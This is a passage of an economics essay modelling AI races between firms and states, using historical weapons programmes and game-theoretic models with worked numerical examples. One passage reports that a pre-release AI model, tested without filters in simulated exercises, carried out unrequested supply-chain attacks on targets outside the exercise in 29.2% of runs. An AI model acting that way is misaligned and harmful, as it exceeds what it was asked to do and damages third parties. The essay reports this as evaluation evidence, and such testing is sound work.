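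The choice between the two figures can change a decision, a problem similar to that of the factory filter in the first section. Gayer's example was the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's proposal to cut emissions from power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected it to produce $30bn of climate benefits in 2030 at a cost of $7.3bn. Only $2bn to $7bn of those benefits would have gone to Americans, so a government that counted only national climate benefits would have rejected the plan. The EPA also expected large health benefits from cleaner air.

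The losses a state counts also change with its government. *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change* (Rowell, 2015) explains that US regulators had traditionally left foreign harm out of their analyses entirely. The Obama administration counted global damage from carbon. President Trump's first administration counted only domestic damage, which lowered the official estimate without making the climate any safer. President Biden's administration went back to counting global damage. The EPA's later global estimate for 2020 was $190 a tonne at a discount rate of 2%, according to *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. In 2025 Trump's second administration told agencies to ignore the cost of carbon unless a statute required them to consider it, as Agarwala and Tol note.

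Carbon is an imperfect guide because each tonne does a little damage in many places, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin one country or kill everyone. Americans are about 4% of the people who would die in an extinction, but they are everyone the US government is supposed to protect. The government would therefore have ample reason to avoid extinction even if it didn't care about foreigners, though it would spend less on avoiding it than the world should.

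### The people who do the counting

Governments don't necessarily act in their countries' interests, because the people who decide have interests of their own. If a US president has two years left in a four-year term and the risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the next decade, only a fifth of that risk falls within his term. Higher share prices and a lead over China, however, would help him immediately. Xi Jinping faces no term limit, so he may plan further ahead, but voters can't remove him if he gambles badly.

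Agencies also have reasons to exaggerate a rival's strength. In the late 1950s, US Air Force analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had at most a few dozen. The air force stood to receive more money if politicians believed the higher figure, so it had an interest in a high q in the condition above.

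AI companies and their investors can make the same appeal. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that the committee raised more than $125m in a year, and cites a poll in which 76% of Americans said AI needed regulation. The federal centre that evaluates AI models has a budget of $10m, so the government has little capacity of its own to check what companies tell it about the danger.

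Voters can punish a government only for risks they know about, and governments keep military projects secret. The public learned about the projects that most resemble a race to AGI later than it learned about the others.

### What states did in earlier races

In 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen and burn the whole planet. Hans Bethe did the calculations and always maintained that they had ruled the reaction out. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of such a reaction had been more than about three in a million.

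Three in a million is a strict limit by the standards of the AI debate. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, it meant about 6,900 expected deaths, about 420 of them American. The war killed an average of roughly 30,000 people a day. But a few scientists secretly settled the question for everyone on Earth, including neutral countries and the enemy. The best-known written analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. They also found that the reaction would not sustain itself, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

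The Manhattan Project began because its scientists feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found documents showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The race continued without its original rival because the war with Japan, and the power the bomb would bring afterwards, had become the reasons to hurry.

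American conduct gave the Soviet Union even less justification for its biological weapons programme. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme in secret. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same until he visited their old facilities in 1991. Soviet officials developed both anthrax and smallpox as weapons, even though they knew smallpox could spread back to their own people.

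In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living or working downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat until 1992. According to Alibek, they responded to the accident by moving anthrax production to Kazakhstan. The deaths count towards L because the government lost its own citizens, but it continued the programme.

Officials at nuclear weapons plants sometimes deliberately exposed people to radiation. In December 1949, just over three months after the first Soviet atomic test, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to learn how to detect Soviet plants from a distance. The accident at Three Mile Island thirty years later released less than a hundredth as much. Hanford's managers had been monitoring iodine on pasture for years, but they did not warn the families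 downwind, who found out in 1986. Soviet managers at the Mayak plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa River from 1949, although villagers drank from it, and moved some of the villages only years later.

A state can also avoid paying for harm even when it could easily afford to. US law protects the federal government from many lawsuits over policy decisions, and Soviet citizens had no realistic way to sue their government.

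These are some of the worst cases, and private companies have terrible records too. Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. Governments have also held back. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers thought they added little to nuclear deterrence and would be easy for weaker countries to copy, so b and M were both small. The historical record fits the idea that states are cautious when they think they have little to lose by it. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that states are naturally more cautious than companies.

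### How Washington and Beijing see the race

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 sets a national aim of "global AI dominance", as Ferguson notes. A government with that aim highly values being first, and the US government has a realistic chance of being first because American companies are at the frontier.

The United States may be more focused on developing frontier models, and China on spreading their use once they exist, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is consistent with this, since it sets targets for the use of AI across the economy.

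Their model shows why the difference matters. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner receives A and the other country receives B, a smaller gain from adopting what the winner built. If both go at the normal pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a slower rival is therefore worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

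before counting the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose x is 30%, A is $50tn and B is $10tn. Accelerating is worth $8tn. A country that is very good at adopting other people's technology might raise B to $40tn, and accelerating would then be worth only $2tn.

Abraham and colleagues assume that B, the payoff from losing the race, is positive, so losing is still profitable, but less so than winning. American officials who expect China to coerce them if it wins would give B a large negative value. Much of the disagreement about racing is about the value of B, which better safety research won't settle.

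China may not be content to come second. US export controls restrict its access to the best chips, so it may emphasise adoption partly because it can't compete on equal terms at the frontier. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, so it doesn't seem to be waiting for someone else to build it. Adoption can also make a country dominant by itself. In Sytsma's model, a country that uses AI widely can turn the resulting data and income into a lasting lead, even without runaway self-improvement. Deploying AI too quickly throughout an economy also carries risks, whether or not the models are the world's best.

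### Leaders, followers and everyone else

A leading power has room to slow down. If the United States is nine months ahead, a three-month pause for testing should raise q only slightly. But the leading power also has the most to lose from a long pause, and if its leaders think that losing any of their lead is dangerous, they won't slow down.

A trailing power starts with a higher q. Sytsma finds that a follower's efforts to catch up work much better while the gap is small, which is a reason to hurry early. Yet a follower also gains the most from an agreement that slows the leader. If China called for a slowdown, its rivals would struggle to tell whether it feared a catastrophe, wanted time to catch up, or both.

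Most countries have no frontier developer. Ferguson counts only one AI company in Europe, France's Mistral, and its best model ranked 114th on the leaderboard he consulted. A country such as Nigeria, with nearly 3% of the world's people, can't win the race or change who does, so b and q barely affect its decisions, but it still has its own L. Climate change has a similar pattern. Africa produces about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide, but *Urban and non-urban contributions to the social cost of carbon* (2024) estimates that it suffers between 19% and 38% of the damage, depending on the method.

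These countries don't all want a slower race. Cheap AI doctors and teachers might be worth more in Nigeria than in the United States, which already has plenty of human ones. Taiwan has special reason to fear a Chinese victory, so it may prefer a fast American programme to a slow one even though it would also suffer in any catastrophe.

A few of these states also have considerable influence over the race. The most advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make, and the Dutch government controls exports of the machines. Taiwan makes most of the chips. Nigeria has nothing comparable to withhold, so its influence depends mostly on diplomacy and on what it can negotiate as a customer.

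## When does bearing more of a catastrophe's cost slow a competitor down?

A country with frontier developers of its own has a more direct influence on the race than one that only controls machines or chips, because it can hold its developers back. A developer can also hold itself back. Either of them will race if

gain from racing > added risk × own loss

This is the state's condition from the previous section in a form that also fits a firm, and the added risk is again only the danger that the actor's own decision creates. The table applies it to an invented firm and to the state in that section's example, leaving out any harm from a rival's victory:

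| Actor | Gain from racing | Own loss | Added risk | Expected loss from racing | Races? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $0.5tn | $1tn | 2% | $0.02tn | Yes |
| State | $5tn | $980tn | 2% | $19.6tn | No |
| State whose rival races regardless | $5tn | $980tn | 0.1% | $0.98tn | Yes |

The firm would race at any added risk below 50%, while the state would race only if the added risk were below about 0.5%. Bearing more of the harm therefore makes the state much more careful, but only while no rival is racing. Once a rival races, the state joins in, even though it still has just as much to lose, because holding back would prevent so little of the danger.

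A dangerous rival doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the rival's programme has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the state's own programme has an independent 2% chance. The state's programme still adds 1.8 percentage points to the total risk, because it could cause a catastrophe in the 90% of cases where the rival's doesn't. The added risk falls to about 0.1 percentage points only if both programmes would cause much the same catastrophe. That could happen if the danger comes from the first system of a certain kind, and the rival would build one a month after the state with similar safeguards.

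The lower the added risk, the more of the losses the firm would also have to bear before it held back. At an added risk of 2%, it would hold back if it had to bear more than $25tn. At 0.1%, that threshold rises to $500tn, over four times the world's annual output.

Formal models of AI races began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's in 2016. Later models differ on whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone, and much of the difference comes from their assumptions about added risk.

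### When a shared loss cancels out

The players in Tan's game are two states, each able to deploy AGI at any moment. The first to deploy is the leader, who pays a cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it ruins both states, and each of them loses D. The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D

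The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both. A state that compares leading with following subtracts one payoff from the other, and the ruin disappears. It will want to lead whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose AGI is worth $10tn to the state that leads, costs $1tn to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. The follower gets none of that value, and ruin would cost each state $100tn. The leader's expected payoff is $8tn − $20tn − $1tn, or −$13tn, and the follower's is −$20tn. Each state would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If ruin cost each of them $1,000tn, the payoffs would be −$193tn and −$200tn, and leading would still be $7tn better.

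Tan calls the range of values of V at which a state deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from $1.25tn to $26.25tn, above which deployment has a positive expected value. Raising the cost of ruin to $1,000tn extends the region to about $251tn but leaves its start at $1.25tn, so a larger catastrophe lowers the expected value of deployment without making deployment less likely.

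The result depends on the assumption that a state can't make the world safer by waiting alone. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it before deployment, so both states would benefit from a joint delay. But if only one state waits, its rival deploys when that state would have, with the same safeguards, so the state adds no risk by deploying AGI itself.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. With the same numbers applied to a first strike, and 80% now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, striking would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded $26.25tn. A larger D, here the damage from retaliation, would raise that threshold. It deters the state because the state can avoid the loss by waiting.

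Tan also assumes that both players would lose the same amount in a catastrophe, and leaves unequal losses to later work. Judging by the algebra, this assumption seems unnecessary. Each player compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower, and the two cancel out whether the player is a firm with $1tn at stake or a state with $980tn at stake, so the share of the cost that a player bears makes no difference to when it deploys in this game.

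The loss does have to be the same for a player whoever deploys, which is true of extinction. It isn't true of an accident for which the leader has to pay damages and the follower doesn't, which is why Tan thinks liability could slow a developer down. (Tan's other proposal is to share the prize.)

The probability of ruin matters slightly more than its size. If a near-disaster convinced both states that AGI had only a 40% chance of being safe, they would deploy it only if it were worth at least $2.5tn, instead of $1.25tn. If AGI were worth $10tn, they would still deploy it. Tan therefore doesn't expect smaller disasters, or "warning shots", to slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs.

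A larger catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival deploy first would raise the probability of ruin by ten percentage points. If ruin would cost the state $100tn, deploying first is worth an extra $10tn to it. If ruin would cost $1,000tn, deploying first is worth an extra $100tn. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If each state believes its own AGI is safer, both will hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

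### When slowing down makes the frontier safer

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that competitors can restrain themselves even if they care only about profit. In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change their minds at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed pace. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk per year (the hazard) may grow as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

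Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls, more slowly, with its rival's. Suppose a firm's own full-speed development raises its profit at a rate of 60% a year, while its rival's lowers it at 40% a year. If both race, each firm's profit grows at 20% a year, compared with 10% if both keep pace with a safety threshold that rises at half of full speed.

For simplicity, let the hazard be the same everywhere above the threshold. If it is below 10% a year, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the danger, and they can't sustain an agreement to pace. In symbols, this limit is

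(1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

Above a second, higher limit, a firm would slow down even if its rival kept racing. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold. If it slows to the threshold's pace, it gives up 30 of the 60 points of profit growth it would gain at full speed, but it avoids any danger until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 30% a year, this brief period of safety is worth the lost growth. Above this limit, given by (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone), but racing at all times no longer is.

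Between 10% and 30%, both outcomes are possible. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to respond in kind, and race if it expects the other to race regardless.

Better safety research reduces how much firms give up by holding back. If the threshold rose at nine-tenths of full speed, the limits would fall to 2% and 6%. At a hazard of 8% a year, the firms would then pace, whereas with slower safety research they would race. Fudenberg and Koh find the same tendency when the hazard grows with distance, though in some versions of their model racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as AI.

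The firms in the model lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted some of society's losses would be more willing to pace. If each firm in the example counted public losses equal to its own potential loss at each moment, its expected loss from each percentage point of hazard would double, and the limits would fall from 10% and 30% to 5% and 15%. Unlike in Tan's game, an actor that bears more of the loss here slows down.

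Neither limit is an estimate for real AI companies. Nobody knows the annual risk of an AI disaster well enough to say whether it is above or below 10%, let alone how that risk changes with each new model.

Pacing as they define it also doesn't guarantee a slowdown. If safety is far behind, the leader may prefer to race forever, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and safety might take years to catch up. Their earlier model is more favourable to pausing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes it as one in which disaster strikes when technology crosses an unknown threshold, so stopping ends the future risk. Which version fits better depends on the danger. A pause wouldn't stop criminals from misusing an AI model they had already stolen, but it would postpone the loss of control of one that nobody has built yet.

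### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A firm can respond to its rival's progress only if it can see that progress. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to firms that keep new systems secret until they deploy them. Suppose each system stays secret for six months and the safety threshold moves at half of full speed. A firm that secretly raced would be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival found out. The rival could then race too, but the cheat would keep its lead and the extra profit.

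At low levels of hazard, pacing can't last, however short the delay before deployment. At intermediate levels it can last only if the delay is short enough, and at high levels it can last even if the delay is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, inside the companies so that rivals could learn of hidden progress sooner.

The outcome also depends on trust, which in *Racing to Ruin* means confidence that the rival is rational. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster is certain. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. A company may therefore need to know what its competitor's executives believe, as well as how the competitor is using its computers.

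### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, players can't reduce the risk by waiting, because a rival is ready to deploy the same dangerous technology immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down reduces it at once. A follower that slows down doesn't reduce the risk directly and can even do harm, because the leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is catching up.

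A real leader is probably somewhere between the two. If it is six months ahead, it can make the world safer for up to six months before a rival takes over, but with a lead of only a week it has almost no power to do so alone.

The game by Abraham and colleagues in the previous section contains both situations once it includes the danger: if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. With the same figures as before ($50tn for the winner, $10tn for the loser, and a 30% chance of winning for a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates), each country's payoffs are as follows:

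| Cost of the danger (c) | Own choice | Rival keeps to normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5tn | Normal | $30tn | $17tn |
| $5tn | Accelerate | $33tn | $25tn |
| $12tn | Normal | $30tn | $10tn |
| $12tn | Accelerate | $26tn | $18tn |

When the cost is $5tn, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with $25tn, although each would have had $30tn if neither had accelerated.

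When c is $12tn, a country does better by keeping to the normal pace if its rival does. The game becomes a coordination game, in which each country's best choice is to match the other. This happens once c exceeds $8tn, the expected benefit of accelerating against a slower rival. Any agreement would need some way of punishing cheats if c were below that level, but above it each country would mainly need to believe that the other was keeping its word.

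The last column does not change with the cost of the danger. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is $8tn better whether the danger costs $5tn or $12tn, and it would still be at $1,000tn, because the country bears that cost either way, as it does in Tan's game. A larger catastrophe therefore makes an agreement possible but does not rule out a race.

That conclusion rests on the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. If a second country's acceleration added more than $8tn to the expected cost, that country would do better to keep to the normal pace even while its rival accelerated. In both models, and under the simple rule, a competitor has to compare what it gains by racing with the harm its own racing adds.

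Restraint is also easier while both countries think AGI is a long way off and have profitable things to do in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any period, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose c is $5tn, so accelerating against a slower rival is worth a net $3tn if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% in each period, countries that commit to one pace will keep to the normal one as long as it earns them at least about $0.33tn more per period than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn them at least $3tn more per period than accelerating.

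In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the real race is already what they call a trust dilemma, the more hopeful kind of game. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race would also raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate, provided it can trust its rival to do the same.

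Their argument is a good answer to someone who accepts the military case for racing and ignores the danger. It is weaker against an official who thinks a rival's victory would almost certainly destroy the country and a race is only slightly dangerous, because that official could put survival first and still race.

### What happens when there are more competitors?

The more competitors there are, the less any one of them can reduce the total risk. Suppose a firm can make its own AGI ten percentage points less likely to be catastrophic. If it has one equally fast rival, it has a 50% chance of building the first AGI, so it reduces the total risk by five points. If it has nine such rivals, it reduces the total risk by only one point.

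*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety reduces the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more of the total on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

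They also find that above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects a net loss from achieving AGI. For example, suppose a firm would gain $0.5tn from building a safe AGI and lose $1tn in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. If this firm wins, its expected payoff is $0.3tn − $0.4tn, or −$0.1tn. If another firm wins, it faces the same risk with no chance of the gain, so its expected payoff is −$0.4tn. The firm would rather nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather win.

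Dziuda gives much the same explanation in an article by her school, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). It may help explain why some AI executives warn about the danger of AI while spending billions of dollars on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm in this position might want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that bound everyone would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. A slowdown could therefore be worth accepting even if, as critics say, the companies asking for it are self-serving.

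However, a firm that counts only money doesn't expect to lose by winning unless the risk of catastrophe is high, above one in three in the example. Anthropic's shareholders would probably expect to profit from winning at any risk its executives would admit to. The result applies better to people who also fear for their lives than to a limited-liability company.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a credible promise to develop AI more slowly and safely, because its rivals respond by slowing down too, which reduces the danger they pose. The promise must be hard to break, since rivals would have little reason to change their plans in response to a blog post that the board could withdraw next month.

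Restricting computing power doesn't always make the race safer. In the model, extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make it less dangerous because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. The model supports limiting the number of competitors more strongly than limiting what each can spend. It also suggests that a cautious public project could sometimes help.

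### How much would it help to bear the whole cost?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two reasons for racing. Laboratories compete for a prize that favours the fastest, and each considers only its own share of the danger. The more research they do, the faster AI develops and the greater the risk. The approximate probabilities of catastrophe below are for the paper's main example, which has three laboratories. The figures for the full race and for coordination are inferred from the paper's other results.

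| What the laboratories face | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A contest, with each counting only its own share of the danger | 75% |
| A contest, with each counting all of the danger | 33% |
| No contest, with each counting only its own share of the danger | 12% |
| Full coordination | 6% |

Making each laboratory count all of the danger more than halves the risk, but leaves it several times higher than under coordination. Removing the contest reduces the risk more. Undercounting the danger and competing with rivals also reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as though every private gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from beating its rivals.

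These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The strength of the contest in the model is set so that three racing laboratories put 50% of their effort into research. With two laboratories the figure falls to 11%, and with four or five it rises to 95%, the highest the model allows. Real companies are unlikely to react that strongly to one more competitor.

### When firms are too slow

Competition can also push in the other direction. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product in the first period or test it then and perhaps release it later. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period. Each firm pays for part of any harm its own product does.

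In their model, a monopolist chooses the right release date for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits, the condition given in the first section. Two competing firms may release too early even when this condition holds.

Suppose a firm that releases now expects to lose $1bn in the first period, because its product may prove unsafe and it would then have to pay damages. There is a 90% chance that both firms' products are safe, and testing would reveal whether they are. If they are safe, the market is worth $10bn in the second period. The firms split it equally if they enter together, but a firm that enters before its rival gets $7bn.

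If both wait, each expects $4.5bn. If only one releases early, it expects 90% of $7bn, minus the $1bn loss, or $5.3bn. The other would expect only $2.7bn by waiting, so it does better to release early as well and expect $3.5bn. Both therefore release early, and each expects $1bn less than if both had waited.

Larger damages would make both firms wait here. Early entry is worth $1.8bn to each firm, so raising each firm's expected loss from $1bn to $2bn would be enough. Unlike Tan's shared ruin, this loss falls on a firm only if that firm releases an unsafe product, so it can avoid the loss by waiting.

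Firms can also release too late when testing is unreliable and their products are very similar. Each firm then has an incentive to let its rival's customers discover the faults, so it may wait even though the two firms would make more money in total by releasing immediately. As the probability that a product is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher probabilities, they are right not to release early.

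The model fits survivable accidents much better than extinction, because it depends on a firm being able to withdraw its product. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the firm can take it offline and everyone can learn from the mistake. After an extinction, no one would be left to withdraw the system.

### When the players are states

A state usually has far more to lose than a firm, but this makes it more cautious only if its restraint reduces the total risk. A state can reduce that risk more than any one firm can, because it can restrain all of its developers at once. If Amodei is right that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a leader that paused for six months would probably be overtaken by another American company. If the US government paused all of them for six months, China might only just catch up. A government's decision to race therefore probably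 adds more risk than any one company's.

The players in Tan's model are already states, and their larger losses don't slow them down. If anything, the model gives states a stronger reason to hurry than companies have, because a company that comes second usually keeps some customers. If the follower in the example kept 30% of the value, AGI would have to be worth about $3.1tn before either player deployed it, compared with $1.25tn if the follower got nothing. A state that expects to lose its independence if it comes second is close to getting nothing. But a nuclear power that could keep its independence after losing the race, as Fearon expects, has less reason to rush.

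Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. States could be much better at pacing than firms because they may also count harm to their people. If a state valued that harm at nine times the future income it stood to lose, the limits in the example would fall from 10% and 30% a year to 1% and 3%. But a state that values power gives up more by slowing down, which raises both limits. Governments also hide military programmes better than companies hide products, so pacing could depend on inspections that neither government wants to allow.

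In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a race between two states should be safer than one among a dozen companies, other things equal, because there are fewer competitors. But that holds only if each government controls its developers. If it doesn't, the companies will keep racing one another at home, and the rivalry between governments will give them another reason to hurry.

The model by Choi and colleagues applies less easily to states, because no international court could make a great power pay for most of the harm its AI did abroad. A state does bear the harm its AI does at home, which works rather like liability for local accidents. It could also wait for another country to deploy a system first, then learn from the results, as long as any disaster stayed in that country.

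Root's US–China games suggest that the new weapons AGI might make possible and the option of a preemptive strike both strengthen the incentives to compete.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger, but acknowledge that real governments may not. Suppose Washington puts the cost at $5tn and Beijing puts it at $12tn. Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will then do better to accelerate too. The result is the same if the estimates are swapped. When only one government takes the danger seriously, both accelerate.

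## How does the gap between firms and states change as AI becomes more capable?

Those games hold the stakes fixed. As AI becomes more capable, the harm it could do, the value of the companies that build it and the strategic advantage of having it first could all grow, though not necessarily at the same rate.

Because of limited liability, a company can lose no more than it is worth, so its internalised share depends on its value relative to the harm. The table below shows that share for a company worth $1.5tn, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing, and for one worth ten times as much. It also shows the share that falls on the company's home country, assuming all the shareholders and a quarter of the victims live there and that victims can collect the company's full value.

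| Total harm | Company worth $1.5tn | Its home country | Company worth $15tn | Its home country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15tn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1.5tn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $15tn | 10% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| $150tn | 1% | 26% | 10% | 33% |

When the harm is $15tn, for example, the smaller company loses $1.5tn. Its home country loses about $4.9tn, which is that $1.5tn plus a quarter of the $13.5tn that nobody compensates.

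There is no gap between a company and a state while the company can pay for all the harm it could cause. Beyond that point, the gap widens only if the potential harm grows faster than the company's value. If a company grew from $1.5tn to $15tn while the harm it could cause grew from $15tn to $150tn, it would still bear 10% of the cost.

At the top of the scale, the harm an AI could do seems likely to outgrow its developer's value. To pay for $150tn of harm, a company would have to be worth more than the whole world produces in a year. Harm can also rise more abruptly than sales. A model that can help someone design a pandemic is far more dangerous than one that almost can, but customers won't pay much more for it. But investors pay for profits they expect years from now, so a company's value may rise well before its models could do $15tn of damage.

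The table can't extend to extinction, because money is no longer a useful measure when nobody is left to award or receive damages. Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that markets and governments both tend to underinvest in reducing extinction risk. Future generations can't pay for their own protection, and any country that pays for it also protects countries that don't.

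### What the 2026 models show about harm

The best evidence that the possible harm has grown comes from computer security. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest on its scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework reserves "Critical" for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

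The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise by tampering with software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

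This is still a long way from evidence of a catastrophe. The attacks were simulated, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's designation is based on what the model can do and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to do it. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the costliest so far, did about $10bn of damage, according to a White House estimate. An attack a hundred times worse would do $1tn of damage, which a company worth $1.5tn could just about cover on paper. To cause damage on the scale shown in the lower half of the table, an attacker would probably have to disable power or payment systems across several large countries for months.

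Biological weapons could more easily do harm on that scale, but the evidence about them is weaker. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Astra illustrates how harm can outgrow a company's value. OpenAI limits the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so it presumably earns little from the abilities that make the model most dangerous.

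### When a state becomes less cautious than a company

AI may also become more strategically important to states as it becomes more capable. A state loses some exports if a rival has the best chatbot, but it may be unable to defend itself if a rival has AI that can plan a war or break into any network.

The state in the earlier examples has $5tn to gain from racing and $980tn to lose, with an added risk of 2%. Its expected loss of $19.6tn exceeds its gain by $14.6tn, so it holds back if it has no rival to fear. It starts racing once the expected harm from a rival's victory passes $14.6tn, for example if there is a 50% chance of losing more than $29.2tn.

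The next table keeps the chance of a rival's victory at 50% and changes only the harm from that victory and the added risk:

| Harm from a rival's victory | Added risk | Expected benefit of racing | Expected loss from racing | Races? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10tn | 2% | $10tn | $19.6tn | No |
| $60tn | 2% | $35tn | $19.6tn | Yes |
| $60tn | 4% | $35tn | $39.2tn | No |

If AI progress moved this state from the top row to the middle one, it would race for strong systems after being cautious about weak ones. If the stronger systems were also twice as likely to get out of control, the state would be in the bottom row and hold back again. The answer depends on whether the strategic prize or the added risk grows faster, and nobody has good measurements of either.

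Fudenberg and Koh describe the more hopeful case, in which competitors switch from racing to pacing as the danger rises. They also find that a firm has more reason to pace if it cares more about the distant future, because the worst years of a race come late when the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. By the same logic, a president with two years left in office has less reason to pace.

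Once AI could destroy everything the state values, the state's own loss can't rise above $980tn. More capable AI could still make defeat by a rival worse, until defeat is as bad as ruin. After that, the state will become more cautious only if the added risk rises or the rival becomes less likely to win. In Tan's game, where waiting alone doesn't reduce the danger, a larger shared loss never deters anyone.

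Even in the middle row, the state is more cautious than a typical firm. It would race only if the added risk were below about 3.6%, whereas the firm in the previous section, with $0.5tn to gain and $1tn to lose, would race at anything below 50%. But a more valuable company has more to lose. If it were worth $15tn and still stood to gain only $0.5tn from racing, it would hold back at any added risk above 3.3%. At an added risk of 3.5%, the company would want to slow down while its government would want to press ahead.

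The company in this example holds back only because racing would gain it so little compared with what it already has. If the gain also grew tenfold, to $5tn, the company would race at any added risk below 33%. Given its commitments to suppliers, Anthropic probably has much more to gain from racing than the company in the example, so the example may not explain why Amodei and Altman asked for a slowdown in September 2026 and Trump refused.

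### Do richer societies accept less risk?

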